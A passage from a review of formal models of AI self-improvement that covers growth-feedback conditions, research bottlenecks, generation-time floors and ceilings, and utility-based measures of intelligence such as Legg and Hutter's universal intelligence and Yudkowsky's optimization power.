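More capable AI also earns more money, which developers can spend on chips and data that raise capability again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with technological loops between fields of research. Such technological loops existed before AI research assistants. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that better chips power better tools for designing chips.

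Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive when the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. The result illustrates how a little automation elsewhere can add to a strong feedback loop in software, but it does not show how soon software research will be fully automated.

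Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this larger system that sums the contributions of three channels. The first is the core loop. In the second, developers spend AI revenue on training compute and data, which raise capability directly. In the third, they spend it on compute for experiments and automated researchers, which improves algorithms. The condition divides the first and third channels by β, because both weaken as ideas get harder to find. Suppose that, after this adjustment, the core loop contributes 0.8 and the other two channels contribute 0.12 each. The total is 1.04, so the three channels together can sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone.

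The training-compute channel doesn't require AI to do research. A company could in principle accelerate its AI progress by selling AI services, buying chips with the proceeds and training larger models that earn still more. For this channel alone to produce acceleration, a 1% gain in capability would have to bring in enough extra revenue to buy the compute and data for a further gain of more than 1%.

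The economic loop also changes which inputs count as external. Chips that a company buys with its AI revenue are part of the loop, but chips bought with investors' money are external unless better AI attracted the investment. Cunningham and colleagues observe that outside investment, rather than revenue, finances most of AI companies' spending. Past growth in compute is therefore weak evidence of how strong the economic loop is. Cunningham and colleagues also expect this loop to work more slowly than the one through algorithms.

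For the economy as a whole, automated production may matter more than automated research. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all production work, including making more machines. Automated research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

### Cheaper AI and abler AI

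Jones's equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of which contribute to the result. As AI technology improves, AI can do a larger share of the tasks, which he calls capability, and more work per unit of compute, which he calls efficiency. Each kind of improvement runs into a limit if the other stops.

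For example, suppose 100 people work with AI systems that supply as much labour as another 900. Their output can't exceed that of 1,000 researchers, even if AI learns to do almost every task, because the same amount of AI labour is spread over more work. Now suppose AI labour becomes almost free, but people must still do 20% of the tasks. The limit then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. If this elasticity is 0.5, output can't exceed that of 2,500 researchers. If people had to do only 10% of the tasks, the limit would rise to 10,000.

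Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two conditions:

- Cheaper AI: λ × η > β
- Abler AI: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

In this model, A is the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, lies between 0 and 1. If η is 1, the condition for cheaper AI is the same as in the simpler model, λ > β, so Tadepalli has in effect kept that condition and added a second one.

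Exceeding one condition can't make up for falling short of the other, so the slower kind of improvement determines what happens in the long run. When AI companies report a growing list of tasks that AI can do, that is evidence for the capability condition, but it provides little information about whether the supply of AI labour is growing fast enough.

In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but progress can still accelerate if the share they keep shrinks quickly enough. This result assumes that each doubling of A removes the same fraction of the remaining human tasks, indefinitely. If the last few tasks, such as choosing which question to study, were much harder to automate than the rest, the capability condition would eventually fail. The model may also understate what AI could do, because it counts better-than-human work on a task only as a gain in efficiency. Tadepalli acknowledges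 that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

An improvement in AI takes time to return as faster research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay in a model built around a reproduction number, which works much like k in Yudkowsky's reactor example:

reproduction number = recursive gain × operational closure ÷ frontier hardening

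Recursive gain is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing were lost along the way. Operational closure is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and training and reaches the next system. Frontier hardening is the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the combined value of these three quantities is above one, and shrinks if it is below one.

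If AI does all the research and capability is the logarithm of A, the gain that gets through is λ and the hardening is β, so the reproduction number is λ/β, which is the return to research. Burtsev notes that his threshold is closely related to that of Cunningham and colleagues.

Operational closure is a way to measure the losses Lambert expects. If half of the potential gain never reaches the next system, closure is 0.5 and the recursive gain must be more than twice the hardening. Closure is different from autonomy. It can be high in a laboratory whose staff quickly check and adopt good AI suggestions, and it is low in a fully autonomous system whose results fail testing.

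The delay limits how fast the effect of an improvement can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect can grow by at most 20% per cycle, or 44% a year. In the simplest version of the model, extra chips and staff speed up progress but don't change the reproduction number or raise this limit, so fast progress doesn't prove that a loop sustains itself. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for some time.

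Feedback can also speed up progress substantially while staying below the threshold for self-amplification. In Burtsev's simulations, progress gets harder as capability approaches a fixed limit, so every self-amplifying period eventually ends. Without feedback, capability takes 72 years to rise from 50% to 80% of the limit. Feedback too weak to amplify itself shortens this to 53 years, and the strongest feedback he tries shortens it to less than six months. Burtsev chose these strengths for illustration, because no direct estimates of gain, closure or hardening exist yet. The simulations therefore show how widely outcomes could differ, but not which outcome to expect.

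Burtsev also models laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. Improvements would die out in either laboratory alone, but the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1, so improvements compound. This supports Hanson's view that progress can compound across many organizations even if no single project can pull ahead of the others by itself.

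### Acceleration without infinite growth

In Jones's equation with AI labour, any self-sustaining acceleration makes A infinite in finite time. With a return to research of 1.2, each doubling in the table takes 5.6% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 17.8 years. In Tadepalli's model, too, the conditions for acceleration and for infinite growth are the same. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish acceleration from infinite growth.

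Ord shows that growth can keep accelerating while A stays finite at every date if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A rather than with a power of A. He thinks this could happen if, for example, each automated researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the total number of researchers.

The length of each round of improvement matters more. Jones's equation treats feedback as continuous, but a real system has to exist before it can help build the next one. If each round takes six months, only twenty fit into ten years. Even if efficiency doubled in the first round, quadrupled in the second, rose eightfold in the third and so on, it would be enormous but still finite after ten years. For efficiency to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds have to shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. Rounds of a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on meet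 this condition, because they all fit into two years. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total length has no limit.

Ord doubts that generation times can shrink towards zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but he expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months to develop, and new machines for making chips can take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while automation shortens each generation, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally slow near some limit. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would therefore be evidence of acceleration, but not of infinite growth at a particular date.

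### Why full automation is not enough

Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good's explosion may not happen even if machines do all the design work. In the table's example with a return to research of 0.8, progress slows down even though AI does all of the research. Infinite growth would also require ever shorter generation times, which full automation doesn't guarantee. Even when AI can match human researchers at the same cost, companies may keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption.

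Full automation could still bring a large jump in the speed of progress. Forethought expects that developers would soon be able to run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. If efficiency has been doubling every year and research effort rises a hundredfold overnight, a λ of 0.5 implies that progress becomes ten times faster. With a return to research of 0.8, progress then slows, but it returns to its old rate only after efficiency has risen 100-million-fold. That takes about ten years, in which the old pace would have brought a thousandfold improvement. A loop that fails the test for self-sustaining acceleration could therefore still transform AI within a decade, unless a ceiling or a shortage of compute for experiments stopped it first.

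## Models of bottlenecks and ceilings

A feedback loop that can sustain acceleration today may become too weak later, because the elasticities along it can fall as AI improves. Some limits that could weaken a loop would stop growth altogether, while others would only slow or delay it.

### Labour and experimental compute

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If automation supplies far more researchers but no more compute, the result depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

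R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here R is research effort, L is research labour (human and AI), E is experimental compute and a is the weight of labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant whatever the amounts of each input. If σ is above one, labour and compute are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below one, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research effort.

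Suppose that a is 0.5, that L, E and R all start at 1, and that automation then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed.

- Substitutes (σ = 2, so ρ = 0.5): R = (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1)² = 30.25
- Complements (σ = 0.5, so ρ = −1): R = 1 ÷ (0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1.98

With complements, no amount of labour can raise research effort above 2. At the start, 1% more labour adds about 0.5% to research effort with either complements or substitutes, so a company that measured only this effect could not tell which case it was in. After the hundredfold increase, 1% more labour adds 0.9% with substitutes and 0.01% with complements, so the same automation that strengthens the loop with substitutes nearly stops it with complements.

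Even strong complementarity slows AI progress rather than stopping it. In Jones's equation, constant research effort still improves algorithms, though by a smaller percentage each year. More compute also raises the limit. In the example with complements, doubling compute raises research effort from 1.98 to 3.92, so research effort eventually grows about as fast as the supply of chips. Attempts to estimate σ for AI research have been inconclusive.

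The answer may differ between research problems. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Tom Cunningham (2025) points out that if every idea's value is an independent random draw, AI can't help, because only testing reveals which ideas are good. If good ideas follow a pattern, AI can learn it and propose better candidates, so thinking replaces some of the testing. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) (not the Jones of the growth equation) concludes that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

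Even with enough compute, a field may be unable to use a sudden large increase in researchers. Growth models usually assume that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how much effort there already is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* rejects this assumption as implausible. It still finds an explosion probable, so a limit of this kind may only delay one. The timing would also depend on how quickly technology improves people's ability to use more research effort at once.

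### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to make progress come in spurts. In their example, training requires two algorithms whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose AI can improve one of two algorithms but not the other, and each uses 50 units of compute. If AI makes the first algorithm ten times as efficient, the total compute required falls from 100 units to 55. If AI makes it a hundred times as efficient, the total falls to 50.5. The total can never fall below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double.

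The equation has the same form as the example with complements. At first, a 1% improvement in A₂ raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but after the hundredfold improvement it adds only 0.01%. After that, each doubling of A₂ roughly halves the effect of a further 1% improvement. For overall efficiency to keep accelerating then, the loops would have to total more than two instead of more than one, even though the loop through AI has almost disappeared.

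If nobody improves the neglected algorithm, overall efficiency stops rising. If people keep improving it, progress slows to the pace of human research. If AI learns to improve it too, a new spurt can begin, in which case the bottleneck has only caused a delay.

An algorithm can also approach a natural limit. If a kernel, a piece of code that carries out a basic calculation on a chip, is 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. That leaves room for three successive gains of 25% but not a fourth. On a chart, the three gains would look like steady exponential growth until they stopped. This limit is absolute, but it applies to only one algorithm. Others have become more efficient by orders of magnitude and may continue to improve.

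Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a finished model cheaper to run. They expect it to help less in designing new model architectures, where checking results takes far more resources. The most impressive AI-assisted gains may therefore come in the parts of AI development that will soon matter least.

### The apple-picking model

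AI may also be able to make only the easy improvements to an algorithm. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. People pick more slowly but can reach every apple:

share of apples remaining = (h × e^(−r_A × x_A) + 1 − h) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

Here h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_A and x_H are the amounts spent on agents and people, and r_A and r_H are the rates at which each finds apples.

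Suppose agents can reach half the apples on a tree and search ten times as fast as people for the same money (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1). With 2.2 units of spending, agents pick 44% of the apples, and doubling that spending raises the total only to 49%. After the first 2.2 units, people become the better investment, because each unit spent on them picks just under 10% of the remaining apples, high or low. If agents and people worked on separate trees, people would overtake agents after about 6.9 units of spending on each.

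Better AI permanently speeds up research in the growth models where AI multiplies or replaces human researchers. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead produces a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the human pace. These jumps may be hard to see in practice, because companies release new models often and each human discovery can expose further improvements that agents can make.

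Some evidence fits this pattern. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on improving how a small language model is trained. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match the older model GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy called the gains real but not groundbreaking. When METR set agents a similar task, the agents' results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to human labour fell much more slowly. These results show that particular agents reach a limit, but not how far the next generation will raise it.

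Cunningham and Shetty also model agents that work on AI research, so that each apple picked makes the next robot taller. Suppose each extra centimetre of reach exposes three new apples, and each apple adds half a centimetre to the next robot. One centimetre then leads to 1.5 more, and the growth sustains itself. If each centimetre exposes only one apple, it leads to only half a centimetre more, and the robots' growth fades. People keep picking apples at every height in this model, so their apples may eventually make the robots tall enough to reach past a sparse patch.

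No one knows whether AI research has such patches, and Cunningham and Shetty present this version only as a proof of concept. It leaves out the compute that experiments require and the help AI gives human researchers, and these omissions bias the result in opposite directions.

### Narrow capabilities without broad ones

Cunningham and colleagues derive a separate condition under which broad capabilities accelerate along with the narrow ones that improve algorithms. It adds the total strength of the loops through algorithms and narrow capabilities to a term for how the effect of algorithmic efficiency on broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises.

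Suppose the loops total 1.1, so efficiency accelerates. If each 1% gain in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the total for broad capabilities is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls while that of efficiency rises. The weakening could come from a lack of data on practical skills, or of a clear way to grade them. Ord suspects that this lack might hold back current kinds of systems even with unlimited compute.

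This limit slows the growth of broad capabilities without weakening the loop that improves algorithms. It may also be temporary, because a narrow system could discover, for instance, a way to learn from far less data. A narrow acceleration would still matter economically, since it would probably include much of mathematics and programming.

### Algorithms that need scale

Past algorithmic progress may have depended on growing compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible by training small models, changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes improved efficiency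 by less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes at once improved efficiency only 7.9-fold, so the gains partly overlapped.

The researchers then compared LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM was a leading design for language models before 2017, and the transformer replaced it. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of prediction error, but only 1/29 to reach a lower level, which took both designs more compute. A better balance between model size and training data also brings larger gains at larger scales.

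Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain when they extrapolate to the compute of notable models in 2023. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, the better balance contributes 3.7, and all the changes that don't depend on scale contribute only 2.6 combined. The first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain is about 20-fold. Over eleven years, that is roughly 30% a year, compared with 110% a year for developers whose compute kept growing.

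Some apparent progress in algorithms may come from using the same algorithm with more compute. A series of increasingly large transformers of one type seems to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no gain over time when compared with a slightly simpler transformer.

The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long. The study also covers no inventions after 2023, so it can't show whether newer methods, such as reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, depend on scale in the same way.

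Gundlach and colleagues expect that algorithmic progress would slow substantially if compute stopped growing. Companies would lose the extra gains that existing algorithms bring at larger scales, and would find it harder to recognise new algorithms that help only at those scales. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and A, where A rises as algorithms improve. If T is 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100, then have no further effect until the developer gets more compute.

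But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers and AI systems doing the research would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the compute they have. The past record can't show how well that search would go, but the gains of about 30% a year at small scale suggest that algorithmic progress would slow rather than end.

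### A floor on generation time

Ord expects that generation times can't shrink towards zero. If so, the growth rate can also reach a limit. Suppose each generation raises capability A by 50%. The first takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, until the generation time reaches a minimum of one month and A grows by a constant 50% a month.

| Generation | Length | A at the end (start = 1) | Yearly growth at this pace |
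|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 2 | 6 months | 2.3 | 2.3-fold |
| 3 | 3 months | 3.4 | 5-fold |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 5.1 | 26-fold |
| 5 | 1 month | 7.6 | 130-fold |
| 6 and later | 1 month each | 1.5 times the previous value | 130-fold |

With the minimum, A is 7.6 after two years, when it would otherwise have become infinite, and about 1,000 after three years. The growth rate rises until the fifth generation and then stays constant, so growth is faster than exponential at first and exponential afterward.

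This result depends on each generation adding the same percentage. If each added the same amount instead, growth would become linear once the generation time reached its minimum. If the percentage kept rising, growth would stay faster than exponential.

Ord thinks a constant percentage is quite plausible. Growth would then have four phases. Capability would first grow exponentially through human research, and then the growth rate would climb as AI takes over the work. The rate would stop climbing once generations can't get any shorter, leaving exponential growth that is much faster than before. Growth would level off only near a ceiling.

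A simple equation for this last phase is

growth rate of A = k × (1 − A/K)

where k is the growth rate far below the ceiling and K is the height of the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the growth rate is still 99% of k when A has risen 10,000-fold. It falls to half of k at 500,000 and a tenth of k at 900,000.

The height of the ceiling depends on what causes it. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from lower limits set by the available energy and matter, silicon chips, neural networks or training data. A system might also become too large and complex to improve before it reached any of these. A ceiling specific to one technology need not be final. If AI levelled off at the limit of neural networks, a different kind of algorithm could restart growth, but someone would first have to discover it.

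### Physical and data limits

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reviews what could slow AI after it reaches human level. It lists several absolute physical limits: signals can't travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite region with finite energy can hold only so much information. These limits would eventually stop growth for any fixed supply of energy and matter, but they don't determine how capable an AI system could become before reaching them.

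Mathematical limits can also matter less than they seem to, because proving that an exact solution is out of reach establishes little about how good an approximate one could be. No computer can search every possible game of chess, so none can play provably perfect chess this way, but programs play extremely well with far less computation.

The time that physical processes take is a more immediate constraint, though it slows progress without stopping it. Faster thinking by researchers doesn't speed up chemical reactions, biological processes or the construction of chip factories. Simulations can replace some experiments, but not those on systems too complex to simulate accurately. Moving data slows progress in a similar way. As models get larger, data centres can spend a growing share of the time moving data between memory and processors or between chips. Each extra chip then contributes less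 unless engineers find better ways to connect them.

Training data could run short sooner. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade. AI can generate more text, but models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse. Developers can avoid this by using more compute to produce better output. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero used search to find stronger moves than its neural network would have chosen on its own, then trained the network on those moves and repeated the process. Genewein and colleagues think that with similar methods, simulations, and data from agents' own activity, the data shortage could slow progress rather than stop it.

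AlphaZero had the advantage that the rules of each game determined the winner. In programming and mathematics, tests and proof checkers can play a similar role. Many practical skills have no such check, and data about them may have to come from people or from slow experiments. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to slow broad capabilities than the narrow ones that improve algorithms.

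## Measuring intelligence by expected utility

A ceiling can also come from the scale researchers use to measure capability. Utility-based measures rate an agent by its expected utility, or reward, across a set of environments. The best-known one has a maximum by definition, so the scores of any series of improving agents must eventually level off.

Utility is a number that represents how much someone values an outcome. Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that utilities can represent any complete and transitive preferences. Preferences are complete if the person can compare every pair of outcomes, and transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A plan with a 70% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 30% chance of an outcome worth 0.2 has an expected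 utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced many informal definitions of intelligence to one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed it as a formula.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. In chess, the observation could be the position on the board, the action a move, and the reward a point for winning. The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn what earns reward. Its universal intelligence is

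universal intelligence of agent π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, but a long random string almost always has high complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

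Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they wanted the measure to favour agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, which Legg and Hutter use as an example, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads two fair coins will show. The third is a board game like chess. Let their complexities be 1, 2 and 3 bits (real environments would need far longer programs), so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

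| Agent | Buttons (× 1/2) | Coins (× 1/4) | Board game (× 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.333 |
| Board-game specialist | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.175 |
| Simple learner | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.595 |
| Good learner | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.683 |
| Excellent learner | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.733 |
| Upper limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.750 |

The specialist does worse than an agent that acts at random, because it always presses the wrong button. Similarly, Legg and Hutter expect the chess computer Deep Blue to have very low universal intelligence, because it can only play chess.

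In the coin game, exactly one head comes up half the time, so no agent, however intelligent, can expect more than half of the reward. Chance sets this limit, as it may in election forecasting. In the board game, the excellent learner earns 80% more than the good learner, but its total score is only 7% higher. All further progress, in every environment combined, can add less than 0.018 to that score.

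### A maximum by definition

No agent can score above 1 on the full measure, because Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and the weights of those environments add up to no more than 1. Without some limit on total reward, an agent that acts forever could collect infinite reward. The usual solution is to discount future rewards by a fixed percentage per step, but the result then depends on the percentage. At about 5% per step, for instance, an agent has little reason to plan more than 20 steps ahead.

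The agent with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined several years earlier. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It works out the expected reward of every possible course of action, then takes the first step of the best one. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate the complexity of every environment. Even AIXI scores less than 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*).

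Computable agents can nevertheless score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove this with an agent that looks up its actions in a table, which lists what AIXI would do after every possible history up to some number of steps. After that, the agent always takes the same action. If the table covers enough steps, the later rewards count for almost nothing. Nobody knows how to fill in such a table, but the proof shows that computable agents' scores have no upper limit below AIXI's.

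On a scale with a ceiling, gains must eventually shrink. If the maximum is 0.75 and the latest agent scores 0.70, all future improvements together can add at most 0.05. Early gains can grow from one agent to the next, but no fixed gain, however small, can be repeated forever.

This argument follows from the cap on reward and uses no facts about computers, brains or research. Some critics objected that the real universe has no such cap. Legg and Hutter replied that reward is an interpretation of the world, not a physical quantity, and that whoever designs the interpretation can easily keep it within limits. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means that the ceiling is partly a convention. If a laboratory valued every scientific discovery equally, a capped reward would misrepresent its values, because later discoveries would have to add less and less reward.

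### Hutter on the ceiling and the explosion

Hutter (2012) wrote in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that, at face value, the existence of a maximally intelligent agent rules out the intelligence explosion Good predicted. He tested this conclusion on worlds of increasing richness.

In a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, a perfect strategy exists and programs can easily learn it. Once an agent has learned that strategy, a faster computer can't improve its play. This ceiling comes from the game and would appear on any sensible scale.

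Chess also has a perfect strategy in theory, but no real computer can search far enough to find it, so programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter imagines that perfect play has an intelligence of 1 and that programs approach this level within a finite time. Intelligence does not explode on this scale. But if I is a program's intelligence on this scale, someone could report 1/(1 − I) instead. Programs at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as play approaches perfection.

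The programs and their games are the same on both scales. Hutter prefers the first scale because a program at 0.501 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.5, and he doubts that the infinity on the second scale would correspond to a real explosion. His preference is reasonable for chess, but it is based on intuition. Chalmers recognized the same difficulty, noting that rescaling could make his argument for an explosion fail.

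Hutter's third world is the real one, where he thinks intelligence might have no upper bound. Even if it has one, he suggests that tiny differences near the top could decide which agents survive or gain power, as fractions of a second decide races. He calls the comparison weak, but arithmetic supports it for contests with many rounds. An agent that wins 51% of rounds against its rival will win a match of 10,001 rounds about 98% of the time. The same advantage matters much less to agents that work separately on problems of fixed value.

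No one knows how far human intelligence is below the maximum. If it is far below, AI systems could surpass people by so much that people would experience an intelligence explosion, even though the systems later levelled off. If it is already close, AI systems with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible to them. Hutter doubts that people are near the maximum but cannot rule it out. Legg and Hutter could not place people on their scale either. They suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specializes in processing information from the senses.

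### More speed or more intelligence

Hutter also separates an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly. A popular argument for a speed explosion assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of research. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long and computing speed becomes infinite within four years. Hutter expects physics to keep the speed finite, but he mainly asks whether anything would become more intelligent.

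If extra computing power speeds up a simulated world and the AI agents living in it equally, the agents make exactly the same decisions and notice no change, unless they can see a clock outside. If it speeds up only the agents, they have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, though limited information probably limits how much thinking can help. If it speeds up only the world, the agents receive more information before each decision, until they have more than they can process. Extra computing power could also be used to run more agents, which would not make any individual more intelligent but might lead the society to make more inventions per year.

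Universal intelligence depends on which actions an agent chooses, not on how long it takes to choose them, so an agent that does the same work faster gets the same score. But faster or more numerous automated researchers could accelerate research even if the universal intelligence of each stayed constant. This is close to what Ord calls a labour explosion.

Hutter considers an intelligence explosion implausible in a simulated world with fixed computing resources, even if the algorithms improve. He gives no estimate of how fast they could improve. In the growth models, the answer depends on whether the return to research exceeds one, and the ceiling on universal intelligence gives no information about that ratio.

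### Counting in bits

A different measure avoids utilities altogether and uses only the order of an agent's preferences. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, suggested asking how unlikely it is that a random choice would produce a result as good as the agent's:

optimization power in bits = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

An outcome in the top half counts as one bit, one in the top quarter as two, and one in the top eighth as three, with each further halving adding one bit. In the table, an agent chooses among 1,024 outcomes, and each outcome's utility is 1 minus a tenth of the share of outcomes at least as good.

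| Rank of the outcome achieved | Share at least as good | Optimization power | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512th | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.9500 |
| 256th | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.9750 |
| 128th | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.9875 |
| 64th | 1/16 | 4 bits | 0.9938 |
| 1st | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 0.9999 |

From the top half to the top eighth, optimization power triples while utility rises by less than 4%. The last seven bits add only about 0.012 to utility. Progress therefore looks steady when measured in bits but appears to level off when measured in utility.

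The opposite can also happen. If only the best of the 1,024 outcomes has any value, as with a safe that opens to a single combination, utility stays at zero through the first nine bits and jumps to 1 with the tenth. Neither measure can replace the other, because bits describe how rare a result is and utility describes how much it is worth.

Optimization power also has a ceiling when the number of outcomes is finite. With 1,024 outcomes, no agent can exceed 10 bits, and with a million, the limit is about 20. A program that tries outcomes at random and keeps the best one needs about twice as many tries for each further bit, so its optimization power grows with the logarithm of its effort. Its returns diminish but don't level off while better outcomes remain.

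Circumstances can also inflate measured optimization power. A commenter on the forum post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first shows vastly more optimization power. Another commenter, responding to *How to measure optimisation power*, objects that the formula ignores resources, so a program that exhaustively searches every possibility gets the highest score. Yudkowsky distinguishes optimization power from intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". By his definition, an intelligent agent must use its resources well and succeed at many kinds of problems, but the formula measures only how good one result is.

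### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter's measure depends on a reference machine, the theoretical computer whose programs define complexity. An environment that a short program can describe on one machine may need a longer program on another. For any two machines, the difference in length never exceeds a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight about a millionfold.

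Leike and Hutter show that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment in which one first action brings full reward forever and another brings none. A suitable reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so an agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on which of these actions it takes first. With other machines, AIXI can score close to zero, or an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. They conclude that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective". Hibbard similarly proved that, for any environment the tester chooses, a suitable machine makes every agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment.

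Defenders reply that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter propose using only very simple machines, and expect that switching between them would hardly affect highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, add that very powerful agents would score well on any machine if they could first train on sample environments. They also suggest a machine modelled on the real world, so that common challenges would have the most weight. For their own test they chose a simpler option, a language with only eight symbols, and used randomly generated programs in it as environments. They expected the choice of machine to affect the results, but not enough to make the test useless.

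The replies deal with the extreme examples, but nobody has found a natural reference machine that everyone should use. Leike and Hutter report that one attempt to derive such a machine mathematically failed, and that judging machines by how simply another machine can simulate them only moves the choice to that other machine. The measure has a maximum whichever machine is used, but the choice affects how close a given agent is to it. The same agent could be near the top of the scale under one machine and near the bottom under another.

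### The weight of simple environments

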